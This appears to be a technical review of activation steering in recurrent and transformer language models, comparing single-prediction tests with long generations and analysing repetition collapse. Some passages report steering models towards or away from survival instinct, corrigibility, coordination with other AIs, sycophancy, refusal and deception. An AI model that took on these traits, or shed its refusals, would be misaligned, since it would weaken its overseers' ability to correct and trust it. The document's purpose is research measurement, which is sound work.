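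### What the stability results cover

Halloran and colleagues proved that the largest Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba or Mamba-2 layer is at most zero, so a small disturbance cannot grow exponentially from token to token within the layer. But the theorem allows an exponent of zero, so in a direction whose gate stays very close to 1, an edit could last for the whole answer and repeated edits could add up.

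They tested the practical consequences by measuring how much accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed when models ran with 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, which disturbs every calculation slightly. With one 16-bit format, the average change was 0.10 percentage points for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. With the other format, it was 0.48 for Mamba and 0.41 for Pythia. The two architectures were about equally robust, but errors have almost no chance to feed back through the text in a multiple-choice answer.

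A disturbance can also grow as it passes up through the layers, even when the model is stable across tokens. Mohan and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in the hidden states affected the output of a 130-million-parameter Mamba. The average sensitivity was 75.7, compared with 17.6 for a GPT-2 of similar size, although the Mamba figure varied widely. This is compatible with the proof, because the effect of an edit on a Mamba layer can fade within twenty tokens even if the layer passes on a large change at the token where the edit occurs.

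No comparable proof covers a whole Mamba network whose outputs are fed back as inputs. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) considers such a loop, in which Mamba predicts a physical system's behaviour for a controller. The paper says a stability proof is difficult because the network combines convolutions, input-dependent time steps and products of signals, and it leaves a complete analysis to future work. In text generation, sampling complicates the analysis further.

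### Steering measured on short answers

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) appear to have made the first direct comparison of steering in modern recurrent networks and transformers. They paired the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same dataset, and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-v5 with Llama-2-7B-chat. They used contrastive activation addition with Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice questions on seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

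Steering the residual stream worked in both architectures, but the effects were moderate. The largest shift in the probability of the answer matching the behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Steering hardly changed sycophancy and refusal in several of the models. It affected RWKV less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more consistently across layers and strengths. Paulo and colleagues reported the best layer for each strength, so these figures overstate the typical effect.

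They then built a second vector from the recurrent state in the same way, and adding it to the state also changed the answers. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding the state vector slightly reduced the response.

Paulo and colleagues tentatively suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state, so steering the state as well adds little. This is plausible because each layer writes its input into its state. However, normalisation or limits on the answer's probability could also make the added effect small, even within a single token. The scores are based on the probability of an answer letter, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart or to determine whether the interaction changes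 over a long reply.

### When state and residual edits interfere

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, translated the recurrent states of newer Mamba models into words with a Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect of a state on the model's final activations. One prompt asked what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. In one layer of Mamba-2, "Seattle" was the lens's top word for the recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned. Other concepts behaved differently, so the recurrent state does not hold every intermediate idea continuously.

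In their main steering test, they gave the model a request such as "Name a country". If the model would have answered "Canada", they edited its activations towards "Brazil" and counted the edit as a success if "Brazil" entered the top five next-token predictions. They edited the middle layers at every prompt position, and edits to the state carried forward to later positions.

With an edit rule from earlier work, which exchanges the amounts of the two concepts, joint edits to the state and residual stream succeeded on 114 of 335 trials in Mamba-2. With a new rule, they succeeded on 333. The improvement comes from the rule, since both versions edited both places. The new rule is

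x′ = x + |x·a|·(b − a)

where x is the state or residual stream, a is the direction of the original concept and b that of the target. The absolute value ensures that the edit always points from a towards b. The table shows successes with this rule. In the two-step questions, the model had to use the new concept: after an edit from Brazil to Mexico, for instance, the right answer to a question about language would be "Spanish".

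| Model and task | State only | Residual stream only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, naming the target | 258 of 335 | 291 of 335 | 333 of 335 |
| Mamba-3, naming the target | 662 of 728 | 713 of 728 | 677 of 728 |
| Mamba-2, two-step question | 2 of 90 | 12 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3, two-step question | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

Joint edits helped Mamba-2 name the target, but in the other three rows editing one place alone worked better. On two-step questions, the edited models often produced the new concept, such as "Mexico", instead of the answer that depended on it. A strong push towards a word may suppress the reasoning that should use it, although Wang and Reid did not identify the mechanism. Whether joint edits interfere with each other also depends on the rule. With a version that omits the absolute value, Mamba-3 answered 12 two-step questions correctly after state edits,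 3 after residual edits and 14 after both.

The new rule can also compound across the prompt, even though the gates are below 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that a and b are perpendicular, every gate is 0.9, and new tokens add nothing in either direction. If the state starts with −1 along a and 0 along b, the edit changes these to −2 and 1. At the next token the gates reduce them to −1.8 and 0.9, and the next edit changes them to −3.6 and 2.7. The component along a grows by a factor of 1.8 per token because the size of each edit depends on the state that earlier edits produced. If the component along a starts at +1 instead, the first edit removes it and later edits add nothing.

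Wang and Reid note that repeated edits to the state can add up to larger displacements. When they limited each edit in Mamba-2 to a small, fixed relative size, successes fell from 258 to 49 of 335 trials, although the target's rank still improved in 332. The edit direction was therefore effective at low strength, but the high success rate depended on much larger edits.

Another of their experiments gives some evidence that an edit to the state remains available. They inserted the direction of a word such as "lightning" while the model read a question about injected thoughts. They then supplied the beginning of an answer, stopping where the model had to name the word. Mamba-3 ranked the inserted word first on 49 of 101 trials after state edits, compared with 6 after residual edits. Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention, did so on 93 of 99 trials after state edits and on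 none after residual edits. But Mamba-2 named the word on only 4 of 99 trials after state edits, and Mamba-1 on none. All these experiments score the next token or the start of a short answer.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Researchers can also strengthen what a model already stores. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) scales what RWKV-6 writes to its state at selected tokens in computer code:

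new state = scale·write + decay·old state

Scaling a write by 1 leaves it unchanged, and scaling it by 0 deletes it. The paper calls the effect proportional because doubling the write doubles its contribution to the state. The decay factor stays the same, so an enlarged write still fades at the usual rate. In a transformer, by contrast, attention weights must sum to one, which limits how much extra attention a token can receive.

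Multiplying the stored state would be far riskier. With a gate of 0.9 and a multiplier of 5 at every token, the state would grow by a factor of 4.5 per token, or more than three-million-fold over ten tokens. Mohan and colleagues multiplied parts of one Mamba layer's activations by 5 and others by 2 at inference. Performance improved by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, so the multiplication probably affected the layer's output to later layers, not the state it carried to the next token.

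Their results are weak evidence about long generation. The inputs in their long-context tests had only 100 to 1,000 tokens, and most of the tasks require short answers. Some figures also conflict. The main results include a 17.5% improvement on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, but in a separate comparison, accuracy was 72.5% both with the same kind of steering and without steering.

### One edit before a long reply

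Paulo and colleagues also asked the 7-billion-parameter RWKV for a story about dogs. They added a vector to its state at the last token before the reply, then let it write at length without further changes. Each vector came from one pair of opposing instructions. With "Use French" minus "Write in English" at a strength of 0.5, the model wrote in French about a dog named Harry. With "Write about hate" minus "Write about love" at a strength of 1, it described sullen dogs with scorched fur.

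Stronger edits could damage the reply. A vector for text-message style produced a cheerful message about new AirPods at strength 1, with a dog mentioned only in a hashtag. At strength 2, the whole reply was "U ok?"

Residual steering would normally add its vector at every token of such a story, so a single edit to the state is a much smaller intervention. Paulo and colleagues published these stories as examples, without scores or matching stories from residual steering, so the stories do not show which method lasts longer or preserves quality better. Radford and colleagues also generated long free-running text, in their case reviews, but did not report how the effect changes with distance.

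The story could have stayed in French even if the edit faded within a sentence. Once the model has written several French words, an unedited copy reading them would probably continue in French. A replay like Berg and Kaiser's could separate the effect of the edited state from that of the words already written, and repeating it at later points in the story would show how quickly the state's effect fades.

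## The same steering vector tested on one prediction and on a whole answer

Researchers often choose a steering vector's layer and strength by measuring its effect on a single prediction. That effect usually carries over to new questions of the same kind, but it is a poor predictor of the vector's effect on long answers. Even a vector that helps a model finish partly written answers may not help it write whole ones. In the clearest example, a vector more than doubled a model's success at completing partly written solutions, but accuracy fell from 67.6% to 25.6% when researchers applied it from the first token of every answer. Compounding may have contributed to that fall, but the two tests also differed in their problems, token limits and starting points.

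### What a single prediction leaves out

Many single-pass tests of steering use questions with two possible answers. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scored them as

score = p(matching letter) / [p(matching letter) + p(opposite letter)]

where the matching letter marks the answer that shows the behaviour. The score ignores every other token. In an invented example, steering lowers the matching letter from 40% to 4% and the opposite letter from 40% to 1%. The score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although 95% of the probability now lies on tokens that don't answer the question. In free generation, the model would usually sample one of those.

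The one-prediction test also ends before the model reads any of its own output, so it can't detect repetition, a change of subject or a failure to stop. Scoring longer texts solves this only if the steered model writes them. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) found contrastive activation addition less effective than earlier studies had reported, but it used continuations written by GPT-4, so the steered model never had to continue from its own mistakes.

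Few studies directly compare a steering vector's effect on a single prediction with its effect on a whole answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls steering in open-ended text understudied, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) leaves systematic tests on more than one token to future work. Raj compared the two on seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He selected layers and strengths on multiple-choice questions, then kept them fixed. The average effect was 0.125 on those questions and 0.124 on new multiple-choice questions.

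Raj then gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. Another language model scored how much of the behaviour each answer showed, from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. With Llama 3.1, answers also failed to end within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when he steered towards hallucination. He removed these cases before scoring, so the table omits the most obvious failures.

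Accuracy showed a similar gap. Raj had chosen steering strengths that should lower accuracy by at most 3 percentage points on any of three multiple-choice benchmarks. On GSM8K, where models write out solutions to arithmetic problems, accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Feedback could explain the larger drop, but so could the different skill that GSM8K tests. With 64 questions per setting, the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings.

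Some conclusions from multiple choice carry over to open-ended text. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ranked layers by how well the steering vector separated its training examples. Trying only the top three layers achieved a median of 97% of the best available improvement in multiple choice, and 90–100% in open-ended text. But they built new vectors for the open-ended test, so this shows that the selection method transfers, not that a single vector does.

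Hundia and colleagues' method for checking individual answers transferred less well to open-ended text. For three of the five behaviours, an activation's position along the steering vector almost perfectly indicated whether steering had worked in multiple choice, but the same check was inconsistent in open-ended answers. They also had to exclude settings that produced too much broken text, because a judge can mistake nonsense for hallucination. A similar mistake might explain why Raj's hallucination scores rose when steering in either direction.

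### One vector used in three ways

Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, built a vector from a reasoning model's own attempts at mathematics problems. The model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, attempted 512 problems four times each. One group of attempts reached the correct answer within 8,192 tokens. The other group contained everything else: wrong answers, unfinished answers and correct answers that took longer. Lu and colleagues scaled each activation to length 1, averaged within each group, subtracted the second average from the first and scaled the result to length 1. They then steered with

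h′ = h + α·‖h‖·d

where d is the vector and ‖h‖ is the length of the current activation. They used α = 0.3 at layer 18, so each push was 30% as long as the activation it changed.

The steered model first served as a teacher. An unsteered copy, the student, wrote an answer, and the steered model computed next-token probabilities at each position of that text. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After training, the student averaged 71.9% without steering on four sets of competition problems, up from 67.6%.

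In another test, Lu and colleagues cut off attempts from the less successful group after 25%, 50% or 75% of their length and had the model continue them. The continuations reached the correct answer 26.6% of the time without steering and 66.0% of the time with it.

Finally, they steered the original model from the first token of its answers to the competition problems. Accuracy fell from 67.6% to 25.6%.

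The teacher read only the student's text, so steering could not affect later predictions by changing the text. But because steering was applied at every response position, it could still affect them through altered cache entries. On 256 fixed answers, Lu and colleagues measured how strongly the teacher's predictions would change the student's. This training signal rose early in the answer and then stayed fairly steady, even beyond 16,000 tokens. This is evidence that altered cache entries do not make the effect grow indefinitely while the text is fixed. The measure could miss some growth, though, because the training rule caps how much each possible next token can contribute.

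The cap may also help explain why a model that writes badly under steering can still be a good teacher. Training discards some of the teacher's most extreme corrections, and the student keeps writing its own text.

In the continuation test, by contrast, the model generated up to 12,288 tokens from its own earlier output, and two thirds of the steered continuations still succeeded. Feeding steered output back into the model is therefore not enough by itself to make an answer fail.

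Lu and colleagues repeated the teaching and free-generation tests on four other models, with a new vector for each. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the same competition problems.

| Model | Strength α | Unsteered | Steered from the first token | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 67.6 | 25.6 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.30 | 40.4 | 13.8 | 44.0 |
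| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.10 | 64.1 | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 63.3 | 62.1 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 65.3 |

All five students improved, but steering from the first token improved none of the models by more than 0.1 points. Steering that produced a useful teacher therefore did not necessarily help in free generation, even at strengths too low to cause obvious damage.

Steering changed the last three models' scores by less than 2 points, which could be due to chance with 1,440 answers per condition. The results fit better with damage that depends on steering strength than with repeated pushes that always reinforce one another. If they always did, even weak steering should have caused serious damage at some point in answers of up to 38,912 tokens. But both models with α = 0.3 come from DeepSeek, so the table cannot separate the effect of strength from that of the model.

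### Other explanations for the fall

The fall from 67.6% to 25.6% is good evidence that steering caused harm, because both conditions used the same problems and sampling settings. It is much weaker evidence that the harm compounded, because the successful continuation test differed in several ways.

The continuation test used only attempts that had failed or run long, so steering the model towards a different style of reasoning could improve many of them. On the competition problems, the unsteered model already solved about two thirds, so there were more correct answers that the same steering could make wrong.

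The token limits also favoured steering in the continuation test. A 20,000-token attempt cut at 25% would need another 15,000 tokens to finish at its original pace, but each continuation was limited to 12,288. A vector that shortened the reasoning could let such an attempt finish within the limit and succeed, without improving the reasoning. Lu and colleagues do not report how many unsteered continuations reached the limit. In free generation the limit was 38,912 tokens, so shortening the reasoning helped much less. The sampling temperature also differed, at 1.1 for continuations and 0.6 for free generation.

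The vector probably favours shorter reasoning, because Lu and colleagues defined the successful group partly by length. A vector they built only from correct attempts, by subtracting long ones from short ones, still made a useful teacher. A vector that contrasted correct and incorrect attempts of similar length helped at first, but the student later fell below its starting accuracy. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a 3-million-parameter model trained on arithmetic puzzles. Simple classifiers could predict from the model's activations whether its final answer would be correct, but no vector consistently improved its reasoning.

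Across the fixed answers, the teacher's effect on the end-of-text token was close to zero and slightly negative, so the vector does not simply make the model stop. The teacher made words such as "probably" and "But" less likely in uncertain passages, and "Therefore" and "Thus" more likely in final answers. A model can finish early because it settles on a conclusion sooner, even if nothing directly makes the end token more likely. Settling sooner might help halfway through a solution and hurt at the start, before the model has worked anything out. Lu and colleagues do not report the lengths of the steered answers or describe how they failed, so this explanation remains untested.

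They also chose the strength that worked best in the continuation test. For the main model, they tried 78 combinations of layer and strength. With 512 continuations per combination, luck in picking the best combination could explain a few points of the improvement, but not 39. More importantly, the best strength for rescuing an old attempt may be too strong for writing a new one, and they report no free-generation results for this model at a lower strength.

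Even in a perfectly matched comparison, accuracy could fall sharply without compounding. Suppose steering causes, on average, one error per answer that makes the final result wrong, and these errors occur independently at a constant rate. About 37% of answers would then have no such error, and accuracy would fall from 67.6% to about 25%, close to the observed figure. In an answer of 15,000 tokens, this is one error per 15,000 predictions, which a test on a few hundred single predictions would almost certainly miss.

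Other reasoning models remain accurate when steered from the first token. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) built a vector for confidence in three 32-billion-parameter models. Steering towards confidence at a single token, just after the model had proposed an answer, lowered the probability of a next word such as "Wait" by 22 to 34 percentage points. When they kept steering from such a point onward, the models proposed an answer about four fewer times and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Steering from the start also shortened the answers at comparable accuracy.

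In this case the single-prediction test correctly indicated the direction of the effect on a long response. The task may have made this easier. In about 87% of unsteered responses, the models proposed only one distinct answer but stated it about eight times on average, so there was repetition to remove.

Training a vector for free generation may also help. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained by reinforcement learning raised a model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 21.5% to 25.8%, so a constant steering vector can improve long answers. Lu and colleagues computed their vectors from averages over past attempts and did not test what the model would write under steering when building them.

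### The same vector at different tokens

The position of a push can matter as much as its strength. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, found vectors for verb tense and aspect (the difference between "drives" and "is driving", for example) in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In one small case study, Llama had to repeat the sentence "It is snowing." They added the same past-tense vector at different tokens:

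| Where they added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| All tokens of the verb in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last token of the verb in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Last token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First token of the generated verb | It is snowing. |
| Every generated token | It was a day |

Adding the vector at the generated "It" can change the next word from "is" to "was", but adding it at "is" is too late to change the tense of that word. Steering every generated token also produced "was", but steering the later tokens disrupted the rest of the sentence. The disruption appeared within a few words, so it did not depend on a slow build-up over a long answer.

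The position where steering worked also depended on the task. When Llama had to change a past-tense sentence into the present, none of the edits to the prompt kept the sentence in the past, but steering the generated token before the verb still did. Klerings and colleagues examined only two tenses and three examples per task, so these results show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

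The larger experiment steered every generated token and counted an output as a success if it had the intended tense or aspect and was not degenerate. When the models could write any sentence, steering tense succeeded in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen. When they had to repeat or transform a given sentence, success rates across both models ranged from 18%, for aspect, to 73%.

These scores can still count a failed task as a success. A classifier checked the tense, and rules checked for a verb and for excessive repetition. "It was a day" has a past-tense verb and little repetition, so it could pass every check. The open-ended sentences also changed topic. When steered towards the present tense, Llama answered three differently worded requests for a sentence by describing a 25-year-old each time.

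### Quality across fifty behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours, including double spacing, deception and imitating Marie Curie. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

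Scoring only the behaviour would have missed much of this damage. Steering scored 90.8 for expressing personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model, but only 51.4 for imitating public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person.

As the steering strength increased from 1 to 20, expression of the behaviour typically rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout and approached zero. The average coherence of 49.3 covers "all trials", which may or may not include the strongest settings. If it includes them, coherence at a well-chosen strength would be higher than 49.3.

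In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) found a similar trade-off in summaries. Strong steering consistently caused repetition and false statements. Prompting preserved quality but gave weaker control. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance of control and quality.

Bas and Novak show that steering can damage whole answers, but not that the damage grows as the answer gets longer. They ran no single-pass test and did not score early and late parts of the answers separately, so the text might have been incoherent from the first sentence.

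### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A researcher could isolate the effect of feedback by changing only whether the text is generated by the steered model or by an unsteered copy. The vector, layer, strength, prompts and steered positions would stay the same, and a random vector of the same length would serve as a control. Running both conditions at several strengths would avoid judging free generation only at a strength chosen for another task.

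To test the effect of length, the researcher could compare the first 100 tokens with tokens 1,001 to 1,100 under both conditions, using the same token limit and sampling settings. Answers that never end should count as failures, because removing them makes steering look safer over long answers than it is.

The two conditions also need a common score, rather than the probability of an answer letter for one and a judge's rating for the other. A researcher could measure, at every position, the total probability of words that express doubt, and separately check whether the text still makes sense.

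For the mathematics results, the most informative experiment would be to repeat the same attempts with steering starting 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through each one, under the same total token limit. The researcher could then estimate the risk of a fatal error at each steered token, among answers with no fatal error so far. A constant risk would mean that longer answers fail more often only because they contain more steered tokens. If the risk rose with the number of tokens already steered, but not at the same positions in unsteered answers, that would be evidence of compounding.

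## How steering every token degrades the text

When steering breaks a long answer, the model often repeats a few words until it reaches its length limit. The usual explanation is that the steering vector moves activations outside their normal range, which narrows the model's predictions to fewer tokens, and that once some of those tokens repeat, attention to them in the context makes another repeat more likely. Researchers have measured the displaced activations in steered models and the self-sustaining repetition in unsteered ones, but the connection between the two is still mostly an inference. The best data on how damage grows with the share of steered tokens fit a simple sum of separate errors.

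### From a displaced activation to a repeated word

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, a companion paper to *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) measured how far steering displaces activations. They used a random gate, which gives each token the steering vector with a fixed probability. The displacement at the steered layer grew with the strength of the push, which moved each steered activation further, and with the share of tokens steered, which moved more activations. These results don't show that displacement grows over the course of an answer, because each token's residual stream starts afresh.

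Displacing the activations harms predictions even under teacher forcing. Raj steered four models while they processed fixed passages from Wikipedia, and scored 32,768 predictions per model. Perplexity rose by 6.63% on average. Because the text was fixed, this damage came only from the altered activations, at the current token or in the cache. Predictions tended to be worse when the added vector was longer relative to the typical length of the activations at that layer, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

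The evidence that predictions then narrow is less direct. On Gemma 2 2B, steering every token reduced the share of distinct word pairs in the output from 0.91 to 0.68. But a loop alone would also lower this share, so the drop is not evidence that the narrowing came first. Testing that would require recording the next-token probabilities in the steps before the first repeat. *A Coin Flip Per Token* suggests that steering makes the model's usual continuations less probable, and the model produces repetitive ones instead. This is plausible, but the experiments measure only the repetition.

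Some directions directly promote repetition. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports that activating a single internal feature (a direction that represents one kind of content) caused repetition. Activating another, which represents political campaigns, made the model mention "president" consistently. A steering vector that contains some of a repetition feature could therefore start a loop even if its effects didn't accumulate over steps.

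The third step, from a repeated word to a repetitive context, follows directly from autoregressive generation and needs no experiment.

### How repetition sustains itself

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, studied loops in unsteered models, using prompts designed to provoke them. In one set of prompts, the task was to extract names and other details from long news articles in a strict data format. In the other, it was to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly. The variety of the output stayed high at first, then dropped sharply and stayed low, and the drop came later in larger models.

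Xu and colleagues attribute the loops to attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights. Some heads lock onto the most recent stretch of text. Once a phrase of P tokens repeats, the query at each step is nearly the same as the query P steps earlier, and the keys repeat in the same way. The models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the match between them depends on position only through their distance:

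score(t, i) = Σ q(t, j)ᵀ · R(ω(j)·(t − i)) · k(i, j), summed over all j

Here j runs over pairs of coordinates, and R rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance t − i. Moving both positions back by P leaves the distance unchanged, so score(t, i) is close to score(t − P, i − P). Attention therefore returns to the same place in the phrase as it did one repetition earlier and retrieves almost the same values, which favours the same next token. That token adds another near-copy to the cache.

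The copies' combined share of attention can also grow as they accumulate. In an invented example, each of 100 prompt tokens has an attention weight of 1 before normalisation, and the matching token in each copy of the phrase has a weight of 10. If we ignore all other tokens, the matching tokens receive 9% of the attention with one copy, 50% with ten and 80% with forty.

The derivation starts from text that already repeats, so it explains why loops last but not why they begin. The argument that a loop absorbs small deviations also relies on an assumption about the network's Jacobian rather than a measurement of it.

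The stronger evidence comes from LoopGuard, which breaks loops by deleting the repeated stretch from the KV cache. It checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and long runs of near-certain predictions, and intervenes only if at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists. The model then continues from a smaller cache that keeps the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of older ones and some recent tokens from outside the loop.

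Xu and colleagues counted an answer as a loop if at most 20% of its tokens were distinct, it compressed to at most 12% of its original size, and it ran to at least 2,480 of a possible 2,500 tokens. They tested Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. With the full cache, 93.5–100% of answers looped, depending on the task and model, compared with 1.3–2.7% with LoopGuard.

Limiting the cache size was not enough to stop the loops. Two older methods with the same 1,024-token limit as LoopGuard left at least 97% of answers looping. One of them keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, so it tends to preserve the repeats and discard everything else. The timing of pruning also mattered, as a version of LoopGuard that pruned throughout the answer still left 79.8% of answers looping.

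The guard also made answers less repetitive as well as shorter. For Qwen3-1.7B on the news task, the average answer shrank from 2,495 to 1,326 tokens, but the reported averages imply that the number of distinct tokens rose from roughly 215 to 700. Most answers needed three to five interventions, so the tendency to loop usually returned after the first.

These results show that recent repeats help to keep a loop going. They do not show whether this happens through the text or through the stored state, because deleting a token's cache entry hides both the word and anything else the model stored there. They also do not show whether steered models loop for the same reason. If LoopGuard worked equally well while steering continued, that would be evidence that the repeated text, rather than each new steering intervention, sustains the breakdown.

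### Repetition collapse and truncation collapse

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (ICML 2026) examines how steered answers fail. It applies contrastive activation addition to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for seven behaviours relevant to alignment and has the model write open-ended answers. It distinguishes repetition collapse from truncation collapse, in which the answer breaks off, and sets a quantitative criterion for each.

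Studies define collapse differently. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which steers command-line agents, counts repetition only if the same sentence or phrase appears at least three times with at most minor changes, and truncation only if the output stops mid-sentence and no later step contains a complete sentence. It does not count incoherence or contradiction. An agent that repeats a sentence three times and then recovers has collapsed by this standard, but not by that of *LoopGuard*, which requires an answer to run almost to its length limit.

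A model can also repeat itself in text that appears to progress. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), an unsteered model had to list the 88 constellations. Its first 47 entries were mostly correct, but it then wrote "Volans" for every remaining entry while the numbering continued. A test for exact repeats of whole lines would miss this because each line has a different number.

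The four-step explanation covers only repetition collapse. A single prediction of the end-of-text token can truncate the text, with no loop beforehand. A study that combines both failures into one collapse rate therefore cannot use that rate to measure feedback.

The ICML study found conditions that trigger collapse abruptly. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, perplexity similarly stayed stable at low steering strengths, then rose sharply, with spikes in repetition, while the effect on behaviour levelled off. This pattern fits a feedback loop in which a repeated phrase dies out below some strength, but above it each repeat makes the next one likely enough for the repetition to continue. However, a small increase in strength can also change a single prediction from one token to another, so a sudden change with strength is not evidence of growth over time. Bas and Novak found a smoother decline in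 coherence, although an average over many answers would look smooth even if each answer collapsed suddenly at a different strength.

Collapse also depended on the behaviour and on the direction of steering. Similarly, all of Raj's unfinished answers came from steering Llama 3.1 away from refusal or towards hallucination. Raj chose the strength separately for each direction, so he did not always steer equally strongly in opposite directions.

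An activation that already lies near one edge of the model's usual range leaves that range sooner in one direction than in the other. This might explain the asymmetry between opposite pushes of the same length. The distance moved cannot explain it, because both pushes move the activation equally far. The two pushes may also favour different words, some of which lead more easily into a loop.

The ICML study also found that steering only early tokens reduced collapse while preserving the intended effect. Steering later tokens must therefore have contributed to the collapse, either by affecting each new prediction directly or by amplifying earlier errors.

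### Damage and the share of steered tokens

*Right Token, Right Time* includes a useful dose-response test. Eshraghi and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on 200 instructions, with answers capped at 256 tokens, and steered it with a vector meant to reduce toxicity. They used a random gate to select which tokens to steer. The table gives averages over three random seeds. The repetition score is the share of three-word sequences that recur in an answer.

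| Share of tokens steered | Perplexity | Repetition score | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.0 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 25.6 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 41.2 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Perplexity rises faster between 50% and 80% than at lower shares, but this can happen without compounding. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so if every steered token adds the same amount to that loss, the logarithm of perplexity rises linearly with the share of steered tokens, and perplexity itself curves upwards.

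If log perplexity rose linearly from the unsteered to the fully steered result, perplexity would be 25.8, 30.8 and 36.7 at 20%, 50% and 80%. The observed values are 25.6, 30.2 and 39.9, with a reported spread of 6.4 around the last. Separate, additive errors are therefore enough to explain the curve. The repetition scores fit a straight line about as well.

This does not rule out feedback, which could have raised the fully steered result too. The line would then include its effect. Loops can also lower perplexity, because repetitive text is easy to predict. In one comparison in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, GPT-2 had a repetition score of 0.36 and a perplexity of 8.7 under greedy decoding. When it sampled from the most probable tokens instead, repetition fell to 0.13 and perplexity rose to 30.5. If steering a high share of tokens causes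 more loops, they could therefore partly offset the rise in perplexity from other errors.

The experiment was also unlikely to produce runaway loops, because Eshraghi and colleagues chose the largest steering strength that preserved fluency in a separate calibration, and the answers ended after at most 256 tokens. Most of LoopGuard's interventions came between 800 and 1,300 tokens. LoopGuard's models and prompts were different, but a short test could miss loops that start that late.

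The corrections applied to the activations limited the damage further. The vector points towards toxic text and was applied at a strength of −35. One correction kept the projection onto the vector from falling below zero, so steering could remove an activation's toxic component but could not push it past zero in the opposite direction. *A Coin Flip Per Token* tested this correction together with the rescaling of activations and the repetition penalty. Switching on all three cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third, but the test did not separate their effects. The repetition penalty acts on the choice of tokens rather than on the activations, so part of the improvement may have come from interrupting loops in the text.

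A stronger repetition penalty does not always help. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* found that a penalty of 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases, but 1.30 broke one model's code. On one programming prompt, 22 of 30 answers ran to the maximum length with increasingly faulty syntax. Both Eshraghi papers used a penalty of 1.1.

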